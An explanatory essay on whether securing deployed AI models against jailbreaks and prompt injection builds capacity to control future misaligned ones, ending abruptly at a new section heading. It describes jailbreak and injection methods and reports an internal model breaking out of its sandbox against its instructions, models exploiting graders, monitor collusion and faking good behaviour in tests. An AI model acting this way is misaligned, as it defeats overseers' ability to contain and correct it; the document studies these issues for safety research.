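# Does securing today's deployed AI models build the capacity to control future ones?

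## What securing a deployed model involves, and what control would require

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text. They can answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, act as agents that browse websites, run programs and send messages for a user. A *deployed model* is one that customers or the public can use. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give each deployed model *safeguards*, which are measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. They secure a model mostly by paying people to look for ways around its safeguards, fixing the weaknesses those people find, and repeating the process.

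*Control* is the broader ability of developers and authorities to detect, limit, correct and stop what an AI system does. It covers systems more capable than any on sale today, and harm that nobody asked the system to cause. Researchers and companies disagree about whether securing current products builds that ability.

The best-known weakness in a deployed model is the *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Users of the first version of ChatGPT shared a text called "Do Anything Now", which they could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives that text as an example of a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the term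 more strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt which gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

*Red-teaming* is the authorised attempt to defeat a system's safeguards before attackers do. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI, for example, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological weapons, double its earlier reward. *Flaw* is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any conditions or behaviour that allow someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone means harm. It uses *incident* only for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

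### The life of one flaw

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities and unusually strict safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt it that bypassed the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the findings and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

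A report is useful if the recipient can use it to reproduce the failure. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location, because laws differ by place. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Reproducing a failure is also less clear-cut than with ordinary software, because the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws, it required attacks that hijack an agent to succeed at least half the time.

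In the Fable case, Anthropic reproduced the behaviour and then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new, though it had a stake in that conclusion because its product was offline. On 26 June, CNAS described the severity as still contested, with the administration saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

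There was no agreed scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops there. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021 would rate as severe, but the same behaviour today would rate zero because every scanner already detects it. Severity therefore depends on what else is available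 to attackers as well as on the model. CNAS's proposal adds a measure of depth, which is whether a jailbreak that works in a single exchange also keeps working through a long task that an agent carries out by itself.

The fix was a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or outputs it classifies as harmful. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic published its account on 30 June and restored access the next day. In *coordinated disclosure*, a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after an agreed delay. The Fable case loosely followed this practice, with a government order partway through.

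Most flaws attract far less attention. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a routine that began in May 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI. The institute attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, or train classifiers further.

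### The layers of defence

Any one safeguard can fail, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. *Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, which works when someone simply asks. Classifiers are separate from the model and catch cases in which a clever prompt has got past this training.

Account monitoring is meant instead to make the search for a jailbreak harder. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme for a hypothetical developer, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and the worst cases go to a human reviewer who can report the user to the police. Identity checks make it harder to come back under another name. OpenAI had switched off its bans while UK AISI was testing, but by the end of the tests, building a universal attack set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have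 been banned before finishing.

Reviewing an agent's actions matters once a model can do things as well as write. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them, an attack called *prompt injection*. According to OpenAI, a hijacked browser agent might forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files. Action review limits which tools the agent can use, holds risky steps for approval and keeps a log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends fixed rules that do not depend on a language model's judgement, such as giving an agent that reads a stranger's text no more privileges than the stranger has.

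Part of the case for stacking safeguards is arithmetic. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, gives the example of five layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But they may not fail independently. Refusal training and classifiers both respond to the wording of a conversation, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. A rule that denies an agent access to a bank account fails for other reasons, so it adds more protection than another safeguard that responds to wording would.

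### Repairing software and repairing a model

Ordinary software flaws can often be fixed completely. David C's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

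Jailbreaks have a related cause. A model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and CNAS points out that better examples sharpen this boundary without making it exact. Someone can therefore always look for a forbidden request that the model treats as permitted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier said that patches to machine learning systems in general often fix a vulnerability only partly, and that they cost money or reduce performance. The Fable classifier is an example, because it still fails in some cases and raises extra false alarms.

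People still disagree about how much fixing a jailbreak achieves. Google has said that repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that developers can usually implement a fix, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that supports them. Government testers hid harmful exchanges in an encoding that the classifiers missed, and the company rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness. Blocking a whole class is real progress, but Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

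Fixing a software bug removes it, whereas repairing a jailbreak only narrows the weakness. The repair also leaves the team with a set of attack examples, a retrained classifier and some practice at making such repairs. If the next model needs new safeguards, that practice may be more useful than the patch. Even complete fixes take time to spread. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they first appeared, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made them rare.

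### Harm without an attacker, and models without customers

The work described so far mainly addresses *misuse*, harm that a person causes with a model's help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In July 2026 authorised testers at UK AISI were running tests on OpenAI models when the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers caused by the models' actions. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

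Where a model runs matters too. In 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product built on a deployed model, that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An *internal model* is one that only its developer uses, for research, testing or its own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes a failure involving internal models, inside the company's own systems. Both misuse and misalignment can occur in either setting, since an employee can misuse an internal model and a deployed model can misbehave unprompted.

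Several layers of security become less effective when the possible adversary is the model itself. Banning an account does nothing if no customer is involved, and refusal training relies on the model's dispositions, which are now in doubt. Testing also becomes less informative. The safety argument of Clymer and colleagues depends on an explicit assumption that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and is not, for instance, faking good behaviour because it is being evaluated. That assumption is easy to accept when the adversary is a person trying to jailbreak the model.

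### Four kinds of capacity

*Capacity* here means people, tools, procedures and institutions that someone can use on a later problem, and *transfer* means using them on a problem other than the one they were developed for. Each kind of capacity transfers under different conditions.

Technical tools for securing deployed models include classifiers, action logs, permission systems and software that generates attacks automatically. A tool can help control a later system only if that system's harmful behaviour leaves traces the tool can detect, and if the system cannot recognise the tool and work around it. Someone must also install the tool where the later system runs. For example, a classifier that screens only customers' conversations does not protect against an agent on a research cluster.

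Staff skill is more flexible, though easier to lose. It helps with a later problem only if the engineer has learned how models fail in general, not just the quirks of one product, and is still there and free to work on it. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that knowledge of both conventional security and machine learning might qualify. Its team needed both to combine the two vulnerabilities, which it had at first thought useless to an attacker, with an agent hijacking attack. The resulting chain succeeded about half the time.

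Company procedures determine who receives a warning, who judges it and who may shut a system down. To transfer to the control of future models, they must cover internal models, respond to the company's own monitoring when no outsider has filed a report, and give someone the authority to halt valuable work. They must also work fast enough to keep risk acceptable until a correction is complete. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer needs up to a month to correct a deployment, so its upper estimate of the risk one month ahead must always stay below the level it has declared acceptable. They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but for any correction time τ and acceptable risk T, the upper bound on risk at time t + τ must stay below T. This condition is hard to meet for systems that can do damage within hours.

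Institutions outside the company include government testers, bounty platforms and the bodies that coordinate disclosure, whose reporting channels for AI are still patchy. They need access to the later system, possibly before it is released or even if it never is, and staff who can understand it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows how much access can help. OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute access to unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. For this work to carry over to a dangerous internal model, the developer would have to grant such access even when the findings might stop its research, or the law would have to require it.

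OpenAI says its safeguards for agents already incorporate lessons from its earlier work against biological misuse. Applying lessons from one kind of harm to another within deployed products is a smaller step than applying them to a more capable system that misbehaves on its own.

### The question

Securing deployed models is the better way to build capacity for control if it leaves a developer with more of that capacity than spending the same staff time, money and computing power on an alternative would. A few leftover tools and trained people show only that security work builds some capacity.

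Security work can be well worth doing even when A exceeds S. Stopping a terrorist from getting help with a weapon is valuable whether or not anything learned in the process ever applies to a later model.

How much securing a deployed model adds to future control depends heavily on what the people doing it would otherwise have worked on. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving staff from various other teams. If those people would otherwise have been building product features, the move probably took little away from work on control, and even modest lessons from the safeguards would outweigh the loss. If they would otherwise have been researching how to detect misaligned models, the same lessons might be worth much less than the research they displaced.

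## Three positions on whether the work carries forward

Few people have debated this question directly, but researchers have debated related ones: whether to spend their time on preventing misuse, whether anyone can make an AI system reliable under attack, and whether academic work on jailbreaks teaches anything lasting. Three positions emerge from those debates. The first is that securing deployed models builds much of the capacity needed to control future ones. The second is that it builds very little, because controlling future models involves a different adversary. The third is that security work helps control future models only if developers design it into a system from the start, or apply it to their internal models as well as their products.

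Much of the debate concerns *adversarial robustness*, an AI system's ability to keep behaving as its developers intend when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Resistance to jailbreaks is one kind. In 2013 researchers described how changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make image-recognition software mislabel it. After nearly ten years of work on defences, even the best image-recognition software was still vulnerable.

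### The case for transfer

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, has worked on robustness for a decade and spent most of it expecting attackers to win. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) still called jailbreaks "far from a solved problem". By mid-2026 he had partly changed his mind. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that defenders with the right technology now seem to have the advantage in stopping a model from giving a user detailed harmful help over many exchanges. While an attacker on image-recognition software needs only one wrong label, someone seeking help with a weapon has to keep getting help from the model through a long conversation without the model or any monitor detecting the purpose.

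The progress came in products that real attackers were trying to break, which supports the idea that these attackers teach defenders things no exercise would. Gleave estimates that safeguards need about a year of repeated improvement before they are ready for production. Real customers also expose cases where safeguards treat harmless requests as dangerous. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system classed this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. A test of only forbidden requests cannot reveal that kind of mistake. Such mistakes matter for control too, because engineers will be tempted to switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting harmless work.

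Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute, thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever (*Safeguards in 2025+*, 2025). He considered it more tractable to notice when someone had found one and close it quickly. According to Gleave, many developers now work this way, since retraining a separate classifier is much cheaper and faster than retraining the main model. A company that can fix a jailbreak within days of detecting it has an ability that control would also require.

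But practice may improve only the things people practise. When FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were notably robust on biological weapons and much weaker on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. If a company's skill does not carry over from biology to chemistry within one product, there is less reason to expect it to carry over from stopping hostile customers to controlling misaligned models. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that the gap exists partly because companies made their voluntary commitments about biology and started there, and their small safeguards teams had not got round to the rest. Biology also has a clearer line between harmless and dangerous questions. On his account, the developers could have hardened the other areas but didn't try very hard. This explanation is consistent with the capacity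 existing, but companies would still have to decide to use it elsewhere.

#### When one model supervises another

The main technical argument for transfer is that developers increasingly use AI systems to train and check other AI systems. FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda that predates today's agents. The agenda distinguishes the *main system*, which acts in the world, from *helpers*, which train or check it. A common helper is the reward model, which learns from people's judgements and grades the main system's answers during training.

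Training pushes the main system towards whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader has a blind spot, the main system tends to learn to exploit it, even though no human or machine planned a deception. The agenda rates this risk as high wherever a helper's score drives the training, and as low to medium where the helper only inspects the finished system, because the main system then cannot learn by trial and error how to fool it. Greater ability did not seem to remove the weakness. FAR.AI's researchers had found ways to beat a Go program that was stronger than any human player.

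If this is right, robustness helps a chatbot resist misuse by a terrorist and also helps a grader resist manipulation by the model it is grading. Aidan O'Gara made a similar point about monitoring in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), arguing that having one AI system watch another is less useful if the watcher is easy to fool.

Davies said that most of what he was working on had turned out to be related in some way to his colleagues' research on control and alignment. His examples were the weaknesses of AI monitors, better ways of attacking them, and the habit of thinking like an attacker. Transferring his team's techniques to control and alignment was one of four goals he listed, though he had time for only a few sentences about it. He is well placed to judge the overlap, but he named no tool that had moved between his team's work and his colleagues'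 research.

A more specific example comes from the comments under O'Gara's post, where a researcher at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control misaligned AI, discussed how much a misuse monitor should see. Showing it less gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate it, but also makes it worse at detecting misuse. His team had met much the same trade-off in a study of control, where the monitor was itself an AI system that might be misaligned. That monitor could conspire with the model it was watching if it saw everything, but could not tell sabotage from honest work if it saw too little, for instance a piece of code without the problem the code was meant to solve. An engineer who has designed monitors for products would recognise this difficulty, although the cause is different.

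#### Building systems that tolerate failure

In its 2023 agenda, FAR.AI gave a subjective estimate of a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before *transformative AI*, meaning AI on which a large part of the world economy depends. It put the chance that they would solve it afterwards at 45%, and the chance that they never would at 35%. It set the bar deliberately low, counting robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Even so, the estimates implied an 80% chance that developers would reach transformative AI with helpers that the main system could exploit.

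The agenda therefore presented *fault-tolerant alignment*, methods that keep working even when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable, as the most promising approach. It compared the choice to one in computer security, where engineers can fix the flaws in a program or restrict the program's privileges so that a flaw does little damage. Researchers had already put a great deal of effort into robustness and made only modest progress, while hardly anyone was working on fault tolerance.

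This means keeping the main system and its helpers apart. The main system should have no way to query a helper that only inspects it, and developers should not train on that helper's findings. They should also use several helpers that work in different ways, so that at least one is likely to detect a problem the others miss. A helper that grades during training cannot be isolated as completely, so the agenda suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it under the current grader. The grader then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly in the same way. If the retrained system differs from the original, the original may have been exploiting the earlier version of the grader.

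On this argument, securing products would help with future control mainly by building experience with isolation and restricted privileges, and less by producing hardened models. Deployed agents provide some of that experience, through rules such as those David C recommends for agents that read strangers' text. Robustness still has a smaller role, because any such design relies on a few trusted components that must withstand attack.

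Gleave's more recent optimism doesn't refute the 2023 argument. He thinks defenders have the advantage because an attacker must keep a model helping through a long exchange. But a main system in training only needs to find answers that its grader overrates, and it gets a great many attempts.

#### People, institutions and a cheaper alternative

Supporters of transfer also argue that a field cannot start from nothing when it is suddenly needed. O'Gara expected AI safety to grow to about 10,000 people by the end of the decade, and worried that its few established research directions could not absorb them. He argued that developing more directions in advance would make those later researchers more useful, but asked for no more than 5 or 10% of the research by people already focused on safety.

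Institutions also take a long time to build. In their article on jailbreak disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI still lacks the disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. FAR.AI now tests models for OpenAI before release and tests released models for governments, including for the EU's AI Office, according to AI Frontiers' profile page *Adam Gleave*. Such arrangements need contracts, trusted staff and secure access, which an outside group would struggle to put in place during a crisis.

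One commenter on O'Gara's post added a political reason, that governments will regulate dangerous models only after someone demonstrates the danger. The Redwood researcher agreed that demonstrations are needed but replied that evaluations of dangerous capabilities provide them, and that building countermeasures does little to show the danger.

His larger disagreement with O'Gara was about whether misuse calls for better robustness at all. O'Gara had argued that misuse could lead to catastrophe, that the models of 2023 did not reliably refuse harmful requests, and that progress on robustness was difficult but possible. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which began as a comment on O'Gara's post, proposes a way to manage the danger that its author thought "considerably easier". For biological weapons, the company would leave the relevant science out of its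 main model and offer a second model with that knowledge only to users who had proved their identity. Several different monitors would score each request, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught and report them to the police, so users would have little chance to discover by trial and error what gets through.

Monitors that miss most dangerous requests can still catch a user who has to make many of them. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 dangerous requests, and that the monitors catch only 5% of such requests while flagging one harmless request in a thousand. The chance of catching the user at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. As with stacked safeguards, though, the failures may not be independent, which would make the true chance lower.

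O'Gara's answer was mainly about cost. The less robust the automatic monitors are, the more text people must read. He estimated that paying staff $5 to $15 an hour to read everything a typical ChatGPT subscriber wrote would cost between $6.25 and $18.75 a month, compared with a subscription price of $20. Robust monitors might reduce that cost by 90 or 99%.

If the plan succeeded, misuse would become manageable, but a good part of the resulting capacity would be identity checks, bans and contacts with the police, which can't constrain a misaligned model. The monitors and the experts who read their alerts would be easier to reuse for controlling future models. The plan also doesn't help with models that anyone can download, as the Redwood post acknowledges.

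### The case against transfer

People who want to misuse a model need a motive, the right questions, the skill to do whatever the model cannot, and enough care to avoid detection throughout. In the discussion of O'Gara's post, the Redwood researcher pointed out that a misaligned model could supply all of this itself. It might work towards a weapon for six months, recruiting and training people along the way. Discovery would also help less, because a company that notices misuse can restrict access to its model but may have no way to reach a model that has escaped and is running on hidden machines. Redwood Research's post concludes that, for most people, work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI offers more leverage than work on misuse.

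The two adversaries also differ in their access. An outside user reaches a model after training and mostly interacts with it through text. The main system in FAR.AI's scheme can interact with its helpers during its own training, and it may have access to anything from their general design to their complete code. Cutting computers off from the internet keeps outsiders away, but as *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out, it cannot protect a helper from the system it has to inspect. A company could therefore defend its products perfectly against customers without making any progress on this problem.

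Part of the reply comes from the same agenda. The internal adversary may be only an ordinary training process that happens to find a grader's mistakes, so it need not be brilliant. Gleave has also found that even a jailbroken model tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. He told Cognitive Revolution that if he could have only one safeguard, it would be a monitor that reads the whole transcript, with the model made to reason first. A developer could also run this monitor on an internal model, because it works even when there is no customer to ban. But it works only while the model's written reasoning reveals what the model is going to do, and some ways of fixing misbehaviour could stop the reasoning from revealing this.

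#### How patching can hide failures

In July 2026 OpenAI described problems with an internal model that it had trained to work for very long periods without giving up. In one test the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

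OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions better, and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. Then it restored access. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

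These are reasonable responses to a known failure. The objection is about failures nobody has seen yet, because each round of testing removes only what the tests can detect. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misbehaving, and the tests have a 90% chance of catching each one in half of them and a 10% chance of catching each one in the other half. The first round finds 50 failures, and the developer fixes them all. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are the kind the tests usually miss, so a second round finds only about nine. The number of failures found has fallen by 82%, which overstates the improvement, because the actual number has only halved.

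In that example, each fix at least removes the fault. A worse possibility is that training changes the model's visible behavior but not its disposition. The model that broke out of its sandbox published its results where anyone could read them. If developers repeatedly train against the escapes they notice, they may get a model that doesn't try to escape or one that escapes without announcing it, and they might not be able to tell which from their tests.

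FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that companies will be reluctant to abandon a very expensive system over one failed check, so they will adjust the training and try again. Each attempt gives the system another chance to pass for the wrong reason. FAR.AI cited a similar problem in image recognition, where researchers trained networks to withstand one type of manipulated picture. Some of the networks then passed the usual tests while remaining highly vulnerable to other manipulated pictures.

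None of this establishes that OpenAI's model learned to hide anything. Iteration can also lead developers to the cause of a problem if they look beyond the symptom. In this case the symptom was an escape, and the likely cause was that the model put finishing its task above the limits its developers had set. Better memory for instructions may help with that, but a monitor that catches escape attempts doesn't change the model's priorities.

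The argument also applies to some security work more than to others. Adding a classifier outside the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, cannot teach the model to conceal anything because it doesn't train the model. Refusal training does change the model, and so does using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. FAR.AI wanted to keep inspection results out of training partly for that reason. A developer securing its products would learn a habit that matters later if it kept those results out of training, but a bad habit if it trained the model until nothing set off the monitor.

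#### Results without understanding

Robustness research has a poor record of building on earlier work. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) look back at the decade of work on image recognition and similar systems. Other researchers broke more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, often with standard methods that already existed when the defences came out. Schwinn and colleagues fear that research on language models risks "treading water" in the same way.

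The difficulty lies partly in measurement. Robustness concerns the worst case, which they write as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all permitted changes x̃ to the input x.

Here f is the model and d measures how far its output moves, so δ* is the most damage any permitted change can do. Nobody can compute δ* exactly for a system of realistic size. An attack gives a lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad as the worst example anyone has found. A mathematical certificate gives an upper bound, but certificates do not scale to large language models, so developers have only the lower bound. If testers find nothing, the model may be robust, or the testers may not have been good enough.

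It is hard even to define harm in a language model's output. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but people disagree about whether a given answer is harmful. Researchers often use another AI model to decide, and its judgements may change with its next version. Automatic attacks were also weaker than skilled human attackers at the time, so a model that scored well against them could look safer than it was.

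Javier Rando makes a related complaint about academic work in an essay for ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference. He thinks too many papers exploit a known weakness only slightly more successfully than earlier papers did. When researchers want to test a defence, they still use one of the early automatic attacks and ignore its marginally better successors. He also sees little value in defeating a patch with a small variation, because the result is unsurprising.

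Rando also reports his colleagues' replies. Some said that even incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather those people worked where they might discover more. Others said that models are becoming harder to break. He accepts this too, and attributes most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components. These systems protect users, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the protection comes from better understanding and how much from secrecy.

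Schwinn and colleagues suggest working on smaller problems with clear answers, such as whether an attack can make a model reveal a key it was trained to withhold. They concede that such exercises could miss the failures that matter in real products. They also note that language gives defenders an advantage because it carries meaning that a classifier can use. Classifiers that check requests and answers have worked well, whereas comparable detectors for images mostly failed.

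Both papers describe how a field can work hard for years and have little to pass on, but neither argues that robustness would be useless for control. Their criticism applies more strongly to universities than to companies, since an engineer may learn a great deal from repairing a product without publishing anything. But companies are open to the same criticism if they judge their repairs by whether last month's attacks still work.

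#### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Another objection is that even if the capacity carries over, companies may not need encouragement to build it. The Redwood researcher observed that serious misuse would be a huge threat to an AI company's commercial success. Companies therefore have their own reasons to prevent it, and a charity or safety researcher who helps may add little to what they would have paid for anyway.

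In its 2023 agenda, FAR.AI also expected spending on robustness to rise as vulnerable systems became profitable, perhaps eventually matching global spending on information security. But it expected the largest increase after transformative AI had arrived, which would be late for anyone who needs robust AI helpers while building it. Commercial demand also leaves gaps in protection. The makers of Gemini and Grok apparently knew how to protect a model, but their safeguards covered several kinds of weapon poorly.

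In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave urged researchers to use commercial demand by creating safety techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, because several countries now have leading developers and the least safe model sets the level of risk for everyone. That strategy suits safeguards that customers notice, but it is less clear which customers would pay extra for monitoring of a model that never leaves the company.

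### The case for transfer under conditions

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that the stage at which developers add security determines how much it achieves. They cite several cases from computer security in which repairs did not solve the underlying problem. Their best example is programs written in C and C++, which can read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that they should not touch. Decades of research on defences had little success, and such errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The effective solution is to use a language designed to prevent these errors, such as Rust.

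Internet routing is a less encouraging example. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and the original system cannot check whether those announcements are true. Redesigning it now would be very expensive, so engineers build secure layers on top of it.

Williams-King and colleagues think today's language models resemble the older systems. Developers first train a model on an enormous range of text and then add safety through *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on selected examples. The model can respond to far more inputs than those examples can cover, so practice in patching it would mainly make people better at patching.

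They prefer systems that come with guarantees. In one proposal, the AI must prove that an action is harmless before taking it, and a simple, separate program checks the proof. The checker can be less capable than the AI because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. In another, the system estimates an upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm, and doesn't act if that limit is too high. Either approach would also address the objection about different adversaries, since the check is the same whether the danger comes from a user or from the model.

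Such rigour is expensive. Ordinary commercial software has about 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. NASA spent about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program and brought the rate down to 0.01, or about four errors in total. Ordinary methods would have left 6,000 to 20,000. NASA has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software problems.

Proving that an action is harmless also requires defining harm in terms a program can check, a difficulty that money cannot remove. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the things people most care about, such as human intentions, are hard to formalise. Some of the proposals therefore settle for probabilities. If security work carries forward only when it provides full guarantees, very little of today's work qualifies, and perhaps very little future work will.

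A more modest way to build in safety is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, which anyone can download. This could help with control because neither a hostile user nor the model itself can use knowledge the model never acquired. The method is better suited to biology than to hacking, because harmful and legitimate programming have so much in common.

Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that filtering has not become common because the first stage of training costs far more than any other, and companies do not want to change a process that works. Experiments are affordable, however. FAR.AI estimates that nearly replicating one of Nvidia's smaller models costs about $100,000 per run, and that training a much larger one costs about $2 million. The obstacle he describes is companies' reluctance to let safety staff influence their most valuable process.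 Securing finished products does not reduce that reluctance, which favours the conditional view.

The evidence is more direct on the other condition, that developers apply their security to internal models. Strong safeguards on a product evidently do not ensure that the developer monitors its internal models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of only two models to withstand all of FAR.AI's attacks. Yet Gleave regards the July 2026 incident, in which Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, as a massive failure of internal monitoring.

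Internal use also involves people whom product safeguards were never meant to stop. A robust model might refuse to help even the head of its own company seize power, but that person could then turn to a version without safeguards, like those developers keep for research. Protection would then depend on rules about who may use that version and who must approve its use. A company might develop such rules while securing its products, but it could also sell well-defended products for years without them.

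The worry that a model might fake good behaviour in tests also has a precedent in computer security. Williams-King and colleagues note that malicious software often behaves harmlessly when it detects that analysts are examining it. If a misaligned model did the same, years of passing tests on deployed models would be weak evidence about an internal model. On this view, designers could still use experience of attacks to decide which kinds of failure the next system must rule out, but much of the present work goes into repairing the current one.

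### Four disagreements of fact

Much of the dispute depends on four factual questions. One is whether companies invest enough in securing deployed models to build any capacity, without displacing research on control. The commercial objection depends on companies already having enough reason to make that investment. Gleave's account of the neglected weapons suggests that they address the most prominent danger and put off the others.

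People also disagree about what an organisation learns from repairing a flaw, and whether it retains the lesson. Davies expects a red team's way of thinking to be useful well beyond misuse. According to the patching argument, a company will mostly get better at passing its own tests. If Davies is right, both unfamiliar kinds of failure and repeats of old ones should become less common over time.

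The technical disagreement is about whether a safeguard that stops an outside user can also stop a more capable model that may know how the safeguard works. In its 2023 agenda, FAR.AI expected such a model to find weaknesses in its helpers. Gleave's later optimism is about stopping models from giving users harmful help, and it doesn't contradict that expectation. Testing the expectation would require a strong model with both a reason and an opportunity to get past the safeguard.

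The last disagreement is about institutions outside the companies. Those who think the work carries forward expect the testers and reporting channels that now handle jailbreaks to handle misaligned internal models later. The UK AI Security Institute offers some support for this, because its safeguards team works alongside people who study control. Sceptics can answer that companies still give outside testers access voluntarily, and that a channel for reporting product flaws is of little use for a model no outsider can reach.

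## Do developers invest enough for capacity to form?

Economists have studied for more than twenty years why companies spend too little on computer security. Their main explanation is that the company deciding how much to spend usually bears only part of the loss when security fails. The rest is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who decides. If a language model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The developer's own losses come from lawsuits, fines and departing customers, so it has a financial reason to prevent only those losses.

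Capacity to control later models may be an externality too. Much of its benefit would go to the public and other developers, so a company that considers only its own benefit would invest too little in it.

### Why firms underinvest

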